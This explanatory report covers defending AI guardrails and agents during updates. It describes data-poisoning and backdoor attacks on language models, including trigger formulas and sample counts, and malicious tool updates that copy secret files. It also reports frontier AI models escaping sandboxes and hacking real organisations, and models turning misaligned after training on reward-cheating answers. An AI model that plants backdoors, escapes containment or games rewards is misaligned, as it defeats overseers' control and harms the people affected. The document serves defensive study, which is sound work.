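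The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, and 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Ordinary ratings gave little protection against malicious ones. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

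The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model generally ignored the false facts even when 40% of the ratings were malicious. When half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false facts in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce. With only 200 malicious ratings, it appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. This would make coding agents more vulnerable, since insecure shortcuts are common in the code that models learn from.

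The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. These effects are far smaller than the main results, though the researchers call them comparable. The study used small models without a commercial provider's safeguards, so it is better evidence that an attack through ratings is possible than of how well one would work on ChatGPT.

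### How few poisoned examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that a larger training set makes a few poisoned examples harmless. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught each model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

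The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a company would update a deployed model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

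These results suggest that the number of poisoned examples in *Rapid Poison*, 60, may matter more than their 1% share of the training data. If so, adding harmless prompts until the share fell to 0.1% might help a developer very little. Nobody has tested this for a guard trained through proliferation, and the number of examples needed may depend on the behaviour the attacker wants.

In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full training a provider does before release. Gradual weakening might not help a guardrail like Sangfor's, because the company trains each new version on all the data it has kept, including any poison that no one has removed.

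### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

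The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so training can link the hidden trait to either. It mostly links the trait to the task, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the name is present is:

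L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but Clarke and colleagues regard it as a hypothesis about the cause.

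A harmful trait can behave the same way. The researchers trained a model on answers that cheated a task's scoring, under a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or attitudes, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models.

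This seems to conflict with the finding that extra clean data made little difference to a backdoor. One likely reason is that every fine-tuning set in the study by Souly and colleagues already contained a clean harmful request for each poisoned one, so the model could learn from the contrast before the researchers added more clean data.

A company updating a guardrail should test the complete training mixture, because a batch of incident data may look harmless when the company trains a trial model on it alone, but create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data. The company should still keep clean data in the mixture, since a guardrail needs harmless examples to avoid blocking too much. The language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

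Reading the data may not be enough to catch poisoning either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that survived the strongest screening the researchers tried. Some poisoned examples openly mentioned the attacker's subject, but the researchers concluded that these probably did not cause the attack's effect.

### Protecting incident data

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the protections Uber uses when updating a guardrail that keeps customer-facing agents within their intended tasks. Uber refines the guardrail using mistakes the guardrail made in production. The company records where each example came from, limits how many come from any one source, removes duplicates and keeps separate examples for testing. An independent reviewer settles disputed labels, and whoever proposes a change can't approve it. Uber's published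 benchmark measures how accurately the guardrail classifies messages, so it doesn't show how well these protections resist poisoning.

Human confirmation is probably the most useful of them, if reviewers look for text that serves no purpose in the jailbreak. A reviewer who asks only whether a submission is a real jailbreak would approve the corrupted ones. Checking 300 submissions at two minutes each would take ten hours of work, which several people could finish in a morning. Ming and colleagues say Sangfor's human gate makes its process hard to poison, but they report no test of this.

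Reviewers should also read some of the generated examples, where the poison is easier to see because, for instance, a plain question about contract law labelled "jailbreak" is obviously wrong. If 60 of 3,000 generated attacks are poisoned, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers may not be able to tell poison from an ordinary generation error, since Peng and colleagues' generator also produced many off-target prompts. The safest rule is to remove mislabelled examples whatever their cause and examine the submission behind each one. An automated label check like Sangfor's could check the whole batch.

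That requires provenance records, which link every training example to the submission and contributor it came from. If a submission turns out to be corrupt, the developer can find and remove everything generated from it, then retrain. For a small classifier this may take less than an hour. The records should stay outside the text the model trains on. Clarke and colleagues warn that a tag identifying one source could become a trigger, and suggest removing or standardising such tags before mixing data, though they have not tested this.

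Limits per contributor make the attack more laborious. With a limit of two submissions per person, an attacker would need nine accounts to submit 18 corrupted jailbreaks, which is easy on a public chatbot but much harder in a vetted bug bounty. The limit should apply to generated examples as well as submissions, and it should be a fixed number, because a percentage would let an attacker add more poisoned examples as the training set grew. Grouping near-duplicates would also help, since 18 jailbreaks that reuse one injection could then count as a single source.

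Clean test data has to come from a source the attacker can't submit to, and it needs enough harmless questions on each important subject to measure a false positive rate for each. Such a test would have shown the damage to law questions immediately, while an average over ordinary traffic could have hidden it.

A hidden feature that makes the guard miss attacks is harder to find, because the testers don't know what to look for. They can add many kinds of harmless text to known harmful requests and see whether the new guard changes its verdict, but they can't try everything. The developer could also keep the previous guard running beside the new one and block any request that either rejects. If the older guard predates the poison, it should still catch most of the plainly harmful requests that the feature hides from the new one. Running both guards means checking every message twice and blocking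 every harmless request that either one wrongly rejects.

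## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update: Cisco's system and US guidance

A company that keeps its previous guardrail running can also compare the two versions' verdicts before the new one blocks anything. Cisco, the American networking and security company, has built its release process around such comparisons. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, September 2025) describes how Cisco learns of a new attack, writes a detection for it and releases the detection to customers. All six authors worked for Cisco, which sells the product. The paper explains the design in detail but gives no measured response times or detection rates.

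### From a threat report to a detection

Every night, Cisco's software collects the past day's research papers, security blog posts, vulnerability database entries and reports from threat-intelligence companies. The software may therefore take up to a day to find a newly published attack, unless an analyst adds it by hand.

The software then gives each report a priority from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

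T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the models or applications it affects, and S the credibility of the source. E combines how easily someone could carry out the attack with how easily Cisco could build a detection for it. A report that scores 5 for technique, 4 for models and 4 for ease has a priority of 4.7 if its source has the top credibility score of 5, but only 3.3 if the source scores 1. Cisco gives research papers that have not been peer-reviewed a lower credibility score, partly because some of the attacks in them are theoretical. This is a sensible way to prioritize reports, but it could delay work on a real attack that first appears in such a paper.

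When a report scores above a threshold, a language model drafts a summary that explains how the attack works and whether a simple rule could detect it. An analyst checks the draft against the original source and looks for existing detections that cover the attack.

Cisco then prepares two kinds of protection. For immediate use, an analyst writes a rule in YARA, a tool that security staff originally used to identify malware. A YARA rule can look for a combination of text patterns, such as one phrase together with either of two others. For longer-term use, Cisco adds the attack technique to a program that applies it to a collection of harmful requests, then trains its classifiers on the results.

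This resembles proliferation but is probably harder to poison. Analysts review the attack and the technique becomes code, which leaves fewer ways for one attacker's prompt to shape the training data. But the model that drafts the summaries still reads material from the open internet, and Swanda and colleagues do not report testing whether someone could manipulate it.

### Quick rules and slower classifiers

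The matching rules in RapidResponseBench overfitted badly, and Cisco doesn't expect its own rules to generalise well either. It uses them as temporary protection while it retrains a classifier. The effect of a new rule is predictable because Cisco can run it over every prompt in its database and list which verdicts change. A retrained classifier might also change its verdict on messages unrelated to the attack.

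Once staff have inspected those changes, Cisco tests the complete guardrail in a separate environment. The test is quick and needs little computation because the classifiers haven't changed and the software can reuse their stored scores. Cisco then releases the rule to customers gradually.

A new classifier takes "several days to weeks" to release. Cisco first runs it beside the current version on selected prompts, and staff study the differences. They may correct a systematic error by adding a rule instead of retraining again. Next, the classifier runs in shadow mode, where it classifies live traffic but its results have no effect. Cisco can't always see customers' prompts, so it sometimes has to rely on synthetic or older ones to evaluate the results. If the new version passes, Cisco moves customers to it gradually.

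Cisco never overwrites a released version. It adds the new version alongside the old one, and a central program routes each customer's requests to one or the other. To roll back, Cisco only has to route requests to the old version again. Keeping both versions also lets engineers release unrelated changes without waiting for the classifier tests to finish.

Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by citing security companies whose faulty updates disrupted customers' systems. One example is CrowdStrike, whose July 2024 update crashed Windows computers around the world. That update changed detection content, not the main program, so even a quick detection rule needs to be released gradually.

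### The order of the checks

Most updates could follow a sequence that combines Cisco's stages with the tests in earlier studies. It starts with the checks that need few resources and can't affect users.

| Check | What it can reveal | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the incident | The original attack still works | Any success in repeated runs |
| Unseen variants | Overfitting to the attack | A much higher success rate than on the original |
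| Earlier attacks | Loss of older protection | A clear fall from the best past score |
| Harmless traffic | False positives | A rate above a limit set in advance |
| Shadow mode | Unexpected verdicts on current traffic | Disagreements with the live version that staff can't justify |
| Release to a small share of users | Damage to real work | Failed tasks or too many wrongly blocked messages |
| Full release with a rollback trigger | Problems that the earlier checks missed | Any result past the trigger |

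An operator should replay attacks on a copy of the agent that uses simulated tools. If the firm tested the invoice email on its live office assistant and the update did not block the attack, the test would send out the payroll files.

Shadow mode is also harder to use for an agent than for a guardrail. Two versions of a guardrail can check the same message independently because each only returns a verdict. An agent changes things as it works, so the silent version must not send an email or edit a file that the live version is already handling. Once it has to skip an action, it has no real result to work from in the next step. The operator can instead give the silent version the live agent's history at each step and compare the actions that the two versions propose.

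### How many harmless inputs a test needs

Suppose a new guardrail raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test can't confidently rule out any rate below that. On a service with 10,000 harmless messages a day, a guardrail with a 1% rate would wrongly block 100 of them. More generally, a test with no false alarms in *n* harmless messages rules out rates above roughly 3/*n*. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

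Comparing two versions takes more data. Suppose the old guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages and the new one blocks 1.0%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). The number of messages for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

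With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.010, this gives about 4,700 messages per version. If each version judged only 300 messages, the operator would expect one or two false alarms from the old version and three from the new one. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Shadow mode can reduce the number of messages needed, because both versions judge the same messages and only their disagreements matter. If the new guardrail repeated all of the old one's false alarms and added an equal number of new ones, about 1,600 messages would be enough. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, shadow mode would reduce the number only slightly.

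Labels have to be very accurate for such small differences to mean anything. If 1% of the messages labelled harmless are really attacks, a perfect guardrail will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. Swanda and colleagues therefore consider it unworkable for the labelling error rate to exceed the target false positive rate. Staff can correct most of this problem by reading the messages the guardrail blocked, about 47 of 4,700 at a 1% rate.

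### Why a test set wears out

A test set gives an independent result only if nobody has used it to shape the update. Suppose a developer tries 20 candidate classifiers, none better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A developer who releases the highest-scoring candidate is partly selecting for luck, so that candidate will probably perform worse on new messages than it did on the test set.

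Reading the failures has a stronger effect. When Cisco's staff add a rule to correct false positives found during an evaluation, those errors disappear from the next test on the same prompts, but similar errors on other prompts may remain. A gate like Sangfor's can have the same problem because it allows another attempt after a failure.

The remedy is for the operator to keep a separate test set that the developers never read, and to use it only for the final decision. Even a pass or fail result tells developers something about the set's contents, so the operator should replace it after a few rounds. Recent traffic is a good source of new harmless examples, and attacks that first appeared after the classifier's training data was complete are a good source of harmful ones. Shadow mode also helps because that day's messages are new to both versions.

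### Releasing to a few users and rolling back

A larger first release produces useful evidence sooner. On a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day, a release to 1% of users would take nearly five days to collect 4,700 of them, while a release to 10% would take about half a day. The larger release would also expose ten times as many people to a bad update. The operator should choose the users at random, because volunteers may use the agent differently from everyone else.

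A rollback trigger is a result that the operator decides in advance will lead to withdrawing an update. Suppose the old guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, and the operator will withdraw the new one if it wrongly blocks at least 12 of its first 1,000. The operator would then withdraw an equally good version about 0.5% of the time, one that wrongly blocks 1% about 30% of the time, and one that wrongly blocks 2% about 98% of the time. The trigger guards against serious faults, but the operator needs the larger comparison to find smaller ones.

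Setting the trigger in advance matters because people working on a repair tend to believe it is nearly ready. Chapman (2026), an incident-management consultant, argues in *The fix-forward trap* that this belief is one of the most common reasons outages last hours instead of minutes. Chapman advises teams to stop the harm to customers first, often by rolling back, and to look for the cause afterwards.

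That advice needs qualifying for security updates, because the old version still has the weakness the attacker used. If the firm withdraws the office assistant's new classifier, it should switch off the send-mail tool again or keep some other protection in place. Cisco releases rules and classifiers separately, and a supplier that does the same could withdraw a faulty classifier and keep the temporary rule. OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem when it rolled back GPT-4o to a version that was also too flattering.

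### US guidance on restarting an agent

On 16 October 2026, NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents, and it covers the decision to restart an agent.

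The guidance came after a series of AI models escaped from sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test them. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

The seventh practice is the most relevant to updates. It is to verify and strengthen containment (the limits on what an agent can reach) before the agent resumes activity. For the office assistant, IT would have to confirm that the old keys no longer work and that the new limits on outgoing mail hold during an attempted theft. Restoring the assistant with a better prompt but the same permissions would not meet this standard, even if the prompt passed its tests.

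Several of the preparatory practices also apply to a rollback. The agencies recommend a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, software that enforces it automatically, and drills that include recovery. They also advise companies to define indicators and severity levels for near-misses as well as incidents, and to design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An operator who tests containment only with the original attack would miss many of these misconfigurations.

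The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits on it or oversight of it. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies expressly classify actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the invoice email would not be the primary cause of a control incident.

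The NSA (2026) press release describes the incidents more loosely, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which would include the theft of the payroll files. The definition in the guidance is more reliable, but a firm recovering from a prompt injection can still use the advice on containment, because limits on an agent's access work the same way whether the agent or an attacker caused the problem.

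Johnson also reports that the agencies want executives to learn of the risks and then take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This will slow restarts. A company can accept that delay more easily if staff or software can stop the agent without waiting for an executive.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had recently been through such a restart. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a separate pause in August, which followed another unreleased model's escape from its sandbox.

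On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In them, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

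In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI strengthened the barrier that had failed and now tests it repeatedly, which is close to what the agencies recommend.

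OpenAI also requires a review before its own staff can use a research model, and another before the public can. Staff use works like a small first release, because it exposes the model to real tasks while a fault can harm fewer people. But OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and are unlikely to receive the phishing emails that an accounts department does. A model could pass both reviews and still need the tests for unseen injections and harmless office work.

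These controls are for models in development, so they don't show how quickly OpenAI could stop or repair a customer's agent. Even a halt within 35 seconds would be too late to prevent a theft that needs only one email. A fast halt is more useful against an attack that needs many steps or spreads from one user to the next.

### Updates to an agent's tools

All of these checks assess the agent as it was on the day of the test. Its tools may change afterwards even if the operator does nothing, because other companies and volunteers maintain and update many of them.

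*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found in November that seven widely used agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, let a tool keep its permissions after its code changed, without reviewing the new code. The researchers installed harmless tools, then updated them to versions that also performed unauthorised actions, such as copying a secret file. These actions nearly always succeeded, and the agent usually finished the user's task as normal.

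The attack needs no hidden instructions for the model to read, so a retrained model or an injection classifier has nothing to detect. The agent's own record may show only a normal tool call. Asking the user to approve each call doesn't help much, because the user approves the use of the tool without examining its code.

Kan and colleagues tested several defences. Checking a tool's files can show that it has changed but not whether the change is harmful. When they set a similarity filter strictly enough to block all three malicious updates, it also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones. Automated code review caught almost all the malicious updates when the code was readable but missed most of them when the researchers disguised it. Running a tool in isolation and watching its behaviour worked better, though one malicious version stayed harmless during the test and did harm only in normal use.

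The researchers conclude that approval should apply to the exact code that somebody examined, not to the tool's name. An operator can record a file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents that changes if the file does, and require a new review whenever the hash changes. Because a review can miss malicious code, the operator should also limit what each tool can reach while it runs. For example, a text formatter doesn't need to read passwords or contact an unknown server, regardless of who released it.

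The same protection should cover the operator's own prompts, rules and classifiers. The unauthorised edit to Grok reached users because one person could bypass the review. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend cryptographically signed updates, which let the receiving system check where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. They also recommend separation of duties, so that no single employee can write, approve and release a change. Saved versions need these controls too, because an insider who can delete or alter them can prevent a rollback.
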